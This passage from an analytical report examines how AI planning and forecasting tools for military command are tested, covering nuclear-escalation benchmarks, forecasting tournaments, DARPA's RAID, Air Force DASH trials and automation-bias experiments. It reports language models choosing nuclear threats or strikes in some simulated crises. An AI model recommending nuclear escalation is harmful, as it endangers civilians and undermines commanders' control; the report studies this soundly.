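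Those models are now old, but newer models' answers also vary between runs. The largest such test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), put each question to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Its 76 escalation scenarios offered five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 24% of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

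The 43% sounds worse than it is, because it counts only prompts on which all five answers matched. A model that chose its preferred option 84.5% of the time on every prompt would give five matching answers on 43% of prompts, but any two of its answers would match nearly three times in four. The researchers also shuffled the options for each run, which could account for some of the disagreement, though the models showed only a slight preference for particular positions in the escalation questions. Still, the models gave a mix of nuclear and non-nuclear answers on a quarter of the prompts, which is alarming.

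Consistent advice can still be bad, since a program that always returned the same bad plan would get a perfect score for consistency. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Variation may be greater in tools that work through many steps, such as reading reports, choosing a target area, assigning units and checking the plan. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that each step depends on the previous ones, so an early difference can change all the later steps. If each of ten steps had a 95% chance of coming out the same way on a second run, the two runs would match at every step only about 60% of the time. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports similar variation in 21 simulated nuclear crises between language models. Gemini's results ranged from victory with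 conventional weapons alone to all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, though the scenarios also differed.

Human staffs would also disagree, and neither the nuclear benchmark nor the Taiwan study measured by how much. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) directly compared a language model with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China, and the two agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The model's aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had it write out a discussion among the players or asked only for the team's decisions.

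A newer study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six models with graduate students instead of experts. The models received the same briefings and choices that groups of students had received in four crisis exercises. They matched between 25% and 54% of the students' decisions in the first round but only about 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would match between 17% and 33%, and the models did no better than that in the second round. The students' choices weren't necessarily right, so these results don't measure the models' skill. But a planning tool that uses a language model to play the enemy has to predict human choices over several rounds, and the results give little reason to trust such predictions.

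### AI forecasters on real-world questions

None of these tests compared a forecast with what actually happened. Forecasting tournaments do, and AI systems have improved quickly in them. The systems usually combine language models with software that searches for news and data, and they estimate the probabilities of events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that the results of the AI systems and the humans were statistically indistinguishable, which doesn't prove that the two were equal.

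On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Among hundreds of entrants, other AIs came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a virus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers. The winning developer spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on his system, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

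The victory is impressive, but the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future, a blog whose writer works with one of the AI forecasting companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The scoring may also have helped the AI programs, since the entrants who were closest to the right answer for longest earned the most points. Unlike most people, a program can check the news all night and update every forecast at once.

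Tournament results are still better evidence of forecasting ability than success in a simulator, because the events really happened. It is unclear how much of that ability would carry over to a battle. Tournament forecasters had about four months and could use public information. In a battle, the most important information is secret, late or missing, and the enemy may have planted some of it. The startup FutureSearch needs about ten minutes for a forecast, which is much faster than a human team but too slow if a column of vehicles will reach a bridge in five. Tournament entrants also don't affect most of the events they predict, whereas an enemy who guesses what a tool has recommended can change its plans.

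Commanders also want to know what would happen under each plan they could choose. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year before the article, in which AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems are probably better, but the institute is still preparing a test to measure by how much.

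A correct answer to a conditional question may still not show which plan is better, because a pattern in the records may not be causal, as with the reinforcements at Kursk. If commanders attack at night mainly when they are weak, night attacks will fail more often, but that doesn't mean a commander should wait for daylight.

Developers of AI forecasters can also test a program repeatedly on many past events, giving it only the information that was available beforehand and changing its instructions between attempts. Military developers mostly lack this advantage because wars provide far fewer cases. The closest military equivalents to tournament questions concern slower events with clear results, such as whether a town will change hands by the end of the month. Developers could score those forecasts in the same way, but a good score wouldn't show that the program can predict the next hour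 of a firefight.

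## Trials against human planning staffs

A tool that makes mistakes may still be worth using if the staff would make more. To find out, researchers have to give the software and the staff the same problem and the same information, and score both the same way. Armed forces seldom publish such comparisons, and the most careful one is 20 years old.

### RAID and a live opponent

From 2004 to 2008, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, ran a programme called Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID). Its software predicted what irregular fighters in a city would do next and recommended how an infantry company should respond. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the first two experiments, which took place in 2005.

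Each side's best move depends on the other's, so the software predicted both sides' moves. One part searched through sequences of moves and countermoves, using a few general rules to limit the search. Another inferred from a team's behaviour whether its members were keen or demoralised, and a third looked for feints. Each prediction covered the next 30 minutes and took two minutes to calculate on average, and five at most.

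In a typical game, the friendly Blue force had 18 four-man teams and five armoured vehicles, and the enemy Red force had 20 three-man teams with rifles and rocket-propelled grenades. They fought over one square kilometre of a simulated city. Blue might have to defend four buildings or rescue a downed aircrew. An Army simulator calculated who hit whom, but people directed the movements of both sides. Five experienced wargamers played Red and could use any tactics they liked.

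The researchers played each scenario twice with the same Blue commander, once with RAID's advice and once with advice from two operations experts and two intelligence experts. They left several days between games and varied which came first, so that practice would not consistently favour either source of advice. The Red players were not told whether the software or the staff was advising Blue, and in interviews afterwards they said they could not tell. A commander at this level would not normally have four advisers during a battle, so the researchers set a harder standard for the software than it would meet in use.

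Each game's score reflected Blue's progress with the mission, Red's losses, and the losses of Blue and of civilians. The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of the 18 pairs. If the software and the staff had been equally good, RAID would still have won 11 or more pairs about 24% of the time. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance at 81%, meaning chance alone would produce such a lead about one time in five. Most researchers want that figure to be no higher than one in 20, and confirming a true lead of 3.2 points would take about 40 pairs. However, DARPA's goal was only for a commander with the software to do as well as one with the larger staff, and the results make it unlikely that the commander did much worse with RAID.

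RAID had a clearer lead in predicting where Red would go. On average, the staff's predicted positions were twice as far from the real ones as RAID's were. In some games the software placed 19 of the 20 enemy teams to within one building. It also identified the same demoralised teams as the staff, but 10 to 15 minutes sooner. Neither was good at spotting feints. Red attempted nine, of which RAID identified four and the staff three.

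The researchers tested these position forecasts against what a thinking opponent went on to do, a check that viability ratings do not provide. But halving the error in predicted positions raised the mission score by only about 3 points. A better forecast of the enemy's movements may not help much if the commander can't get his own teams to the right place in time. The commanders also had to keep to RAID's general recommendations, so the experiment measured the value of the software's advice when it is followed. A commander who was free to ignore the advice might have done better or worse.

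The biggest weakness was that the software and the staff both received the exact location, strength and movement of every enemy team. It is much easier to predict where a visible team will be in half an hour than to find one that is hiding.

### When most of the enemy was hidden

Later RAID experiments removed this advantage. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) describes games in which Blue knew the positions of only about 20–25% of the Red force at the start. After that, Blue received only what its soldiers and sensors could plausibly have observed, such as machine-gun fire from a window. The researchers compared how well RAID and the staff estimated the enemy's current positions, which is a different task from predicting its movements.

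To score an estimate, evaluators drew a circle around every position it gave and enlarged all the circles equally until half of the real enemy positions lay inside, then took the radius as the error. The error was 76 metres or less for 60% of RAID's estimates and 115 metres or less for 60% of the staff's. About 34% of RAID's estimates were accurate to within 50 metres, compared with about 10% of the staff's.

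This is a large difference, but the measure leaves out the half of the enemy force that was hardest to find, which may include the team waiting in ambush. Kott and Milks warn that requiring the circles to cover 60% of the enemy instead of half could lead to significantly different conclusions. Each marked position adds a circle, so marking more positions can only improve the score, and the comparison is fair only if both sides mark about the same number. The staff also entered new estimates roughly every 15 minutes, whereas the software logged one every minute. If the analysts compared the two between the staff's updates, some of the staff's error came from outdated estimates. More frequent updates would be an advantage in battle, but they would not show that the software produced better estimates from the same reports.

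Kott and Milks argue that developers should judge such a system by whether its errors are smaller than those of human experts, not only by whether they fall below a fixed limit. They reason that the error in metres also depends on how well the enemy hides and how much the sensors see. The same software might be off by 50 metres against a careless enemy and by 200 against a careful one. A staff that receives the same reports faces the same difficulty, so the comparison isolates the quality of the software.

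Comparing the software's error with the staff's makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether the latest version is an improvement. A commander also needs the error itself, because an estimate that beats the staff's by 40 metres may still be on the wrong side of the street. The argument for this comparison also assumes that deception misleads the software and the staff to about the same extent. In these games, Red did not know whether it was trying to deceive the software or the staff. An enemy who had studied the software could look for tricks that would fool it but not human staff.

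The researchers would have preferred real battles, but they found very few with reliable enough records of enemy positions. They held the games in conference rooms and did not try to reproduce the stress of combat. The Army later tried RAID in exercises with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, where a company commander used it from a command vehicle. Kott and Milks describe how the software fitted into the Army's systems there, but give no accuracy figures.

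### The first two Air Force sprints

In mid-2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The first section described the second trial, with ten plans, and the third, with the damaged air base. The Air Force designed each trial around a single decision from its Transformational Model, and software teams had about two weeks to build tools for it.

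DASH-1 covered the step the Air Force calls "perceive actionable entity", according to ExecutiveGov (2025). In this step, a crew identifies what it could act on, such as an enemy unit to strike or a friendly aircraft to refuel. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports official claims, based on an initial analysis, that the tools helped staff make decisions seven times as fast, deal with twice as many problems and produce three times as many "valid solutions". The colonel in charge said that the machines' errors were "on par with human error".

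The American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. By the second scenario, they had practiced, and that scenario may also have been easier. RAID's researchers had guarded against both problems by repeating the same scenario and varying the order. Practice alone is unlikely to have made the staff seven times as fast, but it could account for part of the gain. If the claim that errors were "on par" means that the same share of solutions was wrong, a staff with three times as many valid solutions also had three times as many invalid ones to find and discard.

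DASH-2, in July 2025, produced the most striking speed result. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that the tools generated ten courses of action in "roughly eight seconds", while a human staff needed about 16 minutes for three. The tools were thus about 400 times as fast per plan. However, their job was probably narrower than Claude's description suggests. In its official account, the U.S. Air Force describes the task as matching weapons to identified targets, and names the generation of full courses of action as the subject of the next experiment.

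Claude said that some of the software's plans were not viable, but its accuracy could still have been "on par" with people's, as officials claimed, because people also produce plans that would not work. Neither source gives the human error rate for DASH-2, so it is unclear whether both did well or both did poorly.

Claude described the errors as subtle. A plan might use the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, for example. Such a mistake is more dangerous than an absurd one, because an officer has to know a lot about sensors to notice it. Checking for these errors also takes time, which the 400-fold figure leaves out. If an officer needs one minute to check each plan, ten plans take about ten minutes instead of eight seconds. The machine's advantage per plan then falls from 400 times to about five, assuming the staff checks its own plans as it writes them. Two of the companies each produced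 more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 at the same rate would take 100 hours.

The U.S. Air Force also reports that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of the recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Claude was similarly confident that developers could reduce the errors if they had more than two weeks. That may well be right, but the 90% is an estimate for problems whose answers the developers had already seen. The corrected tool needs a test on new cases, as do the models that analysts fitted to Kursk.

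If one change would have cut the share of invalid recommendations from 30% to under 10%, more than two thirds of them had the same cause. Ten plans from such a tool therefore offer less choice than they seem to. If the tool has overlooked the effect of cloud on a sensor, it may have done so in every plan that uses that sensor, so a commander who rejects the first plan may find the same mistake in the second.

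### 97% against 48%

In September 2025, participants in DASH-3 had to produce full courses of action. Six companies and one of the Air Force's own software teams took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. According to Henley, the tools produced plans in under a minute, and assessors judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

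Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave Breaking Defense several reasons to think that professional planners would normally produce more workable plans than the 48% figure suggests. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and gave them an hour to solve them. Most of the participants knew Air Force operations in the air, but the problems also involved ships, space, cyber operations and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The organisers also deliberately put the participants under pressure, which had no effect on the software.

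The data were also unfamiliar. Real performance figures for missiles and jammers are classified, and approving new software for classified networks can take months, so the organisers used unclassified approximations. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. According to Ohlund, people often forgot or misremembered details when they had to decide quickly, while the best tools retained everything. Planners who use the real figures every day would have less to memorise. The approximations were new to the tools as well, but this was less of a handicap because a program can look up every number again for each plan.

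The best tool's developers had also helped it by putting all the data into a consistent format, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form the software could use. The published time of under a minute does not appear to include this work. If the data stay the same for months, the tool soon saves more time than the preparation took. In a war, reports arrive in many formats and sometimes contradict each other, so someone would have to keep preparing them, or the tool would have to run on unprepared data. The experiment can't show how much of the 97% would remain in that case.

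Comparing the best tool with typical people also favours the software. Suppose, hypothetically, that the seven teams' tools were equally good and each produced viable plans 85% of the time. If assessors had judged 40 plans from each, the luckiest tool would have scored about 92% on average. Luck of this kind cannot explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but the average tool probably scored noticeably lower than the best tool. The Air Force has not published the other tools' results, or those of the best human team, alongside the 97%.

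Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the number of plans behind the percentages. If 97% is a simple share of the plans, rounded to the nearest whole number, there must have been at least 29. The strength of that evidence would depend on how many separate problems the plans covered, since plans for the same problem are not independent. Neither source reports whether the assessors knew which plans came from software.

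Plans counted as viable in the 97% figure could still need work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. The organisers also observed no hallucinations, a term the official account uses for incorrect or irrelevant outputs. Taken literally, that would include the 3% of plans that failed, so they presumably meant something narrower, such as an aircraft that does not exist.

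DASH-3 may not have tested the weakness Claude described. His example was a sensor unsuited to the weather, but weather appeared in this trial mainly as airfield closures and delays that people added by hand. These mostly test whether a plan has another runway available, so a tool could handle them perfectly and still choose a camera that can't see through cloud.

Despite these reservations, the experiment showed that at least one tool was very good at checking fuel, range and the make-up of a force against 20 pages of rules. This is tedious work that people do badly when they are rushed. Assessors judged the plans, but the published accounts do not report that anyone carried one out, even against a simulated enemy, so the result does not show whether the plans would have worked.

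Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute.

### Three tools in sequence

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in a two-week trial called MASH (the M stands for "multi-decision"). Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the sequence. The first tool recommends actions a force could take against a target. The second ranks the weapons or other capabilities that could carry out each action. The third adds whatever else the operation needs, such as tankers or jamming, then does the same for the next pair of action and capability on the list. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each run used three tools from different companies and that software from the Air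 Force Research Laboratory connected them.

Testing the tools in sequence is more realistic than testing a single step, because the second tool has to work with whatever the first one produces. It is also harder, because errors add up. The most useful number to publish would therefore have been the share of valid plans at the end of the sequence, but neither Henley nor DefenseScoop gives it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed a significant gain in speed.

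The only figure comes from a participant, Captain Adam Sochia. He said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and completed five or six in that time with the tool. He also called the options accurate. By then his team had a week's practice, and developers sitting behind the operators had been changing the tools in response to their comments. This is a good way to improve software quickly, but it also means that the people judging the tools had helped shape them, and that the tools had been adjusted to the kind of problem used to judge them.

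The Air Force held another DASH event in July 2026 (the date comes from a photograph caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, 2026) and announced the results in September. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a crew of Air Force battle managers under a Space Force officer, working on scenarios in which even the rules of engagement changed during the event. Software measured how the crew worked with and without the companies' tools and displayed the results immediately. This gives the Air Force a baseline to compare the tools with, but the measurements Henley mentions cover how the process ran rather than the quality of the plans. Neither this account nor ExecutiveGov's report of 9 September gives an error rate, a validity rate or a figure for speed.

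| Event | Task | Published speed | Published quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, mid-2025 | Pick out what a crew could act on | Seven times as fast | Errors "on par" with human error |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Ten plans in about 8 seconds, against three in about 16 minutes | Accuracy "on par"; validity of 70% in one case |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
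| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one, according to one participant | None |
| DASH, July 2026 | Joint crew, changing rules of engagement | None | None |

The trials have become more realistic, but the published evidence about the quality of the plans has become thinner. This may be only because analysis takes time and a validity rate is harder to define for the problems the Air Force now sets. Ohlund wants future experiments to present ambiguous situations with no perfect answer, in which people have to weigh one advantage against another. Assessors are less likely to agree on whether a risk was worth taking than on whether an aircraft has enough fuel. For such problems, the Air Force would learn more from playing the plans against a live opponent, as DARPA did with RAID, than from another panel of assessors.

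The missing figures matter because the Air Force intends to use what comes out of these events. An officer quoted by Henley said that once the Air Force has validated a tool there, it can move the tool to the classified networks where crews would use it in a war. Those networks hold the real performance data, which may help the tools, but a tool that did well with a company's tidy version of 20 pages would need testing again.

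### A Chinese trial with five officers

Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology have also tested a planning system against five officers with an average of 12 years' experience, in a simulated beach landing resembling an invasion of Taiwan, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. The system combines a language model with live data from the battle. It looks for the unknown facts that the mission depends on, which staffs call critical information requirements. In one case it recommended sending reconnaissance units to check for a possible ambush.

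The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* credits the South China Morning Post for the two main results. The system made decisions 43% faster than the officers, and its accuracy was over 90%. The accuracy figure measures how well the system identified relevant information, though readers could easily take the headline to mean that it was right about the battle nine times in ten.

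DonanımHaber calls the 90% a recall rate. In machine learning, recall is the share of relevant items that a program finds, and a program can raise it by flagging more items. Suppose 20 of 200 incoming reports are critical. A system that flags 100 reports, including 18 of the critical ones, has a recall of 90%, but it also sends the commander 82 reports that are not critical. The press accounts leave out how many of the flagged items were relevant, which is also needed to judge such a system.

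The paper also doesn't explain who decided which information was critical. It admits that the system has nothing to refer to if a commander is new or has no record of past decisions. This suggests that the system may be learning what a particular commander usually wants to know, in which case the 90% would measure agreement with that commander's judgement.

The 90% figure reportedly held under heavy electronic jamming, but results from other studies suggest caution. In MA-Bench, the test of mission analysis described earlier, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found that critical information requirements were the weakest of the twelve planning steps they scored. In one example, Claude Opus 5 produced a question about whether an aircraft carrier group would be available but did not connect it to the decision that depended on the answer. Jamming mainly removes information, and false information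 may be worse. In *WARBENCH*, a model that still scored 0.74 out of 1 for decision quality with 40% of the information missing did much worse when the same proportion was contradictory. None of this refutes the Chinese result, since the systems and tasks were different, but a jamming test doesn't show how the system would respond to an enemy's decoys.

Five officers and one type of operation are also a narrow basis for a claim about human commanders in general. The researchers acknowledge that they trained the system for beach operations and have not tested it thoroughly in cities or mountains. The 43% reduction in the time taken to observe, decide and act is plausible, however. The system reportedly reached its decisions in seconds while the officers needed long discussions, but the other stages presumably still took time.

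### Thunderforge and the 36% figure

Thunderforge is a US project to use AI in planning whole campaigns. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract for the project (DefenseScoop, 2025). The system combines Scale AI's software with Anduril's Lattice platform and language models from Microsoft. The headquarters responsible for the Indo-Pacific and for Europe were to use it first.

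The claim that such tools make planning 36% faster comes from Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on the Defense One news site that advertises a guide for military planners. The page promises a 36% cut in planning time and, separately, "real-world results" from Thunderforge at the two headquarters. It does not state whether the 36% was measured there, what the new time was compared with, or whether the plans were as good as before. Because the figure comes from a vendor's advertisement for its own product, it is much weaker evidence than the Air Force's results, which at least come from the customer.

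The 36% time saving would be more impressive than the Air Force's 90% if it held for the whole planning process. A tool that cuts the time for one step by 90% saves only 9% of the total if that step takes a tenth of the time. To save 36% overall, it would have to make the same cut in steps that take up 40% of the time. Software can't so easily shorten the meetings, approvals and coordination with other commands that fill much of a headquarters' planning time.

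Better evidence could come from exercises in which headquarters try the system. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that Indo-Pacific Command planned to use it in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its staff plans against a simulated enemy. The command had by then run one exercise with AI tools. An opponent who responds would let the command see how a plan turns out in the simulation, as well as how long it took to write. To credit the software with any improvement, the command would also need to compare the results with those of a similar staff working without the software.

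## Experiments on people who use machine forecasts

The commanders in the RAID trials had to follow the software's general recommendations, but commanders can normally overrule a tool, so they may ignore a good forecast or obey a bad one. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's Aegis combat system. Patriot missile crews made the opposite mistake in 2003. Psychologists call the first error algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a program's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. The second is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it.

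Suppose an officer must choose between two options 100 times. The officer alone would be right 70 times and the tool 80 times, and their errors are independent. They would agree on the right option 56 times and on the wrong one 6 times. In the other 38 cases they would disagree, with the tool right in 24 and the officer in 14.

| What the officer does when they disagree | Right decisions out of 100 |
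|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 70 |
| Follows the tool half the time, at random | 75 |
| Always follows the tool | 80 |
| Follows it in 20 of the 24 cases where it is right and 4 of the 14 where it is wrong | 86 |

The officer in the bottom row follows the tool in 24 of the 38 disagreements and does better than the officer who always follows it. To tell whether people use a tool well, an experiment therefore has to record whether the advice was right as well as how often they followed it.

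### Nine thousand civilians and ten aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's.

Each person completed five practice rounds with feedback, then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

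Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it should have contradicted their first answer only about half the time. If participants changed their answer only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in nearly half of the disagreements.

Changing an answer after AI advice is not necessarily automation bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a trained adviser. People who did well in practice changed their answers less often. Those with a perfect practice score changed 18% of their answers after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. The "extensive testing" label made people only about 2 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI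 advice.

The harder rounds raised that likelihood by about 3.5 points. Because they also came last and hid more of the aircraft, the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from time pressure.

Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in what people already knew about AI. They built an index from 0 to 1 using a short quiz and questions about what people had heard of AI and their use of it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest score, rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top. They compared this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

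The drop among people who knew the most about AI is less certain than it looks. Going by the published coefficients, 16% appears to be the estimate for a perfect score of 1, but no participant scored above 0.86. At that score, the same equation gives about 19%, almost the same as for people who knew nothing about AI. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the sample included very few experts.

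Another result is more useful for training. Among people who had done badly during practice, those who knew least about AI changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as they changed wrong answers to right ones. Nearly 70% of the changes made by those who knew most about AI were improvements.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

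| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the better measure because it leaves out the rounds where the advice was right, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

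Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may be the reason, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. The adjusted figures allow for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but not for everything else that distinguishes people who choose a military career.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether a person or a program, was described as extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment it had no bearing on how good the advice was. A staff that trusts a tool because of a vendor's "97%" figure could be in the same position.

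Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. But the advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so people would have to have rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes everyone who kept their first answer because it was already right. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about automation bias but very little about aversion.

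### Serving personnel

The largest experiment with serving personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), tested 2,015 members of the Israeli military on a detailed replica of a real targeting tool. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they were reluctant to accept the algorithm's recommendations, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this reluctance and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

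The task was much closer to real work than identifying drawings of aircraft. But reluctance to accept a recommendation is a mistake only when the recommendation is good, and a commander may want a stricter standard of proof when civilians are at risk. Similarly, an explanation is useful if it helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones, but harmful if it makes them accept more of both.

Officers surveyed about AI are also cautious about trusting it. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, using a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an imagined system to measure how much each one matters. The officers trusted AI more in strategic decisions when it was precise, had a nonlethal purpose, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. They also weighed mission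 success against harm to soldiers and civilians. Lushenko cites a study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers considered largely similar factors. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that US service members questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a war against a near-equal opponent.

These surveys measure what officers say, which may differ from what they would do with a recommendation on the screen and a minute to decide. In the aircraft task, people's beliefs about AI did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice. An army that wants to know whether its officers will catch a tool's errors should test them with recommendations that include errors.

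Some personnel may not look at the tool at all. An article for the Australian Army Research Centre notes that optimists and pessimists both assume personnel will pay attention to such tools. Its writers' experiments led them to question that assumption.

Automation bias may be a more serious problem for soldiers than these experiments suggest, because ten rounds with an unfamiliar adviser are too few for anyone to become complacent. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Soldiers may therefore check a planning tool less if it has been right for three months than if it made a mistake yesterday. The aircraft task also covered only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. It could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to look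 for an enemy reserve because the tool has not displayed one.

None of these experiments reproduces the workload of combat, either. Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes a tool's influence on how people respond to a recommendation from its effect on the number and speed of attacks. An officer who examines one recommendation carefully may not examine the fiftieth that day as carefully.

### Words and numbers

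Critics worry that numerical forecasts look more scientific than they are and will encourage commanders to take risks. Verbal forecasts can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean favourable odds, as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount.

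*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the critics' worry on 407 national-security officials at two US military colleges. About three quarters were military officers, mostly lieutenant colonels and colonels or their equivalents, and the rest were civilians. They read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, with the chances given either in words or as percentages. In one version of the rescue, it was "likely" (65%) that the hostages were at the suspected site and "very likely" (80%) that troops could then bring them out alive. The officials rated their support for acting and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

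Percentages made one group of 199 people more cautious than words did. Their average support for the rescue was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while their average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. The other group, of 208 people, considered three operations in more and less promising versions, and percentages had no clear overall effect on their support for acting.

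The two groups differ less than these results suggest. The first group saw only the version of the rescue described above. For that version, numbers also lowered support by 0.92 points in the second group, and by 0.98 among people recruited online. The effect seems to depend more on the decision than on who makes it.

Friedman and colleagues do not settle why numbers made people more careful. One possible reason is that numbers can be multiplied. Multiplying 0.65 by 0.80 gives the rescue a 52% chance of success, which is much less encouraging than "likely" followed by "very likely". If so, a tool should display the chance of each main step as well as the total, so that a commander can see which steps are riskiest.

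The result may not fully apply to software forecasts. The percentages were round numbers from human analysts and came with a warning that they were subjective and based on incomplete information. A figure such as "91.2%" from a simulator, without that warning, might be more persuasive.

Numbers had a worse effect when officials had to produce them. The group of 208 also estimated the probability that statements about world affairs were true. Half chose from a list of words and half gave percentages. Those who gave percentages had Brier scores 6% to 14% worse, depending on how the researchers converted the words into numbers. The percentage group also chose extreme values more often. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the difference in scores, which was not statistically significant among the better half.

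This matters for any tool that relies on probabilities entered by its users. The South Korean design described earlier requires an estimate of how likely each enemy plan is. If officers enter those estimates, their exaggerations become part of the forecast, which the tool then shows them as a machine-generated figure.

### How well officials estimate without a tool

Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners, who made over 60,000 probability estimates. The resulting paper, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, is the largest public record of how well such officials judge probabilities. Most of the estimates concerned facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

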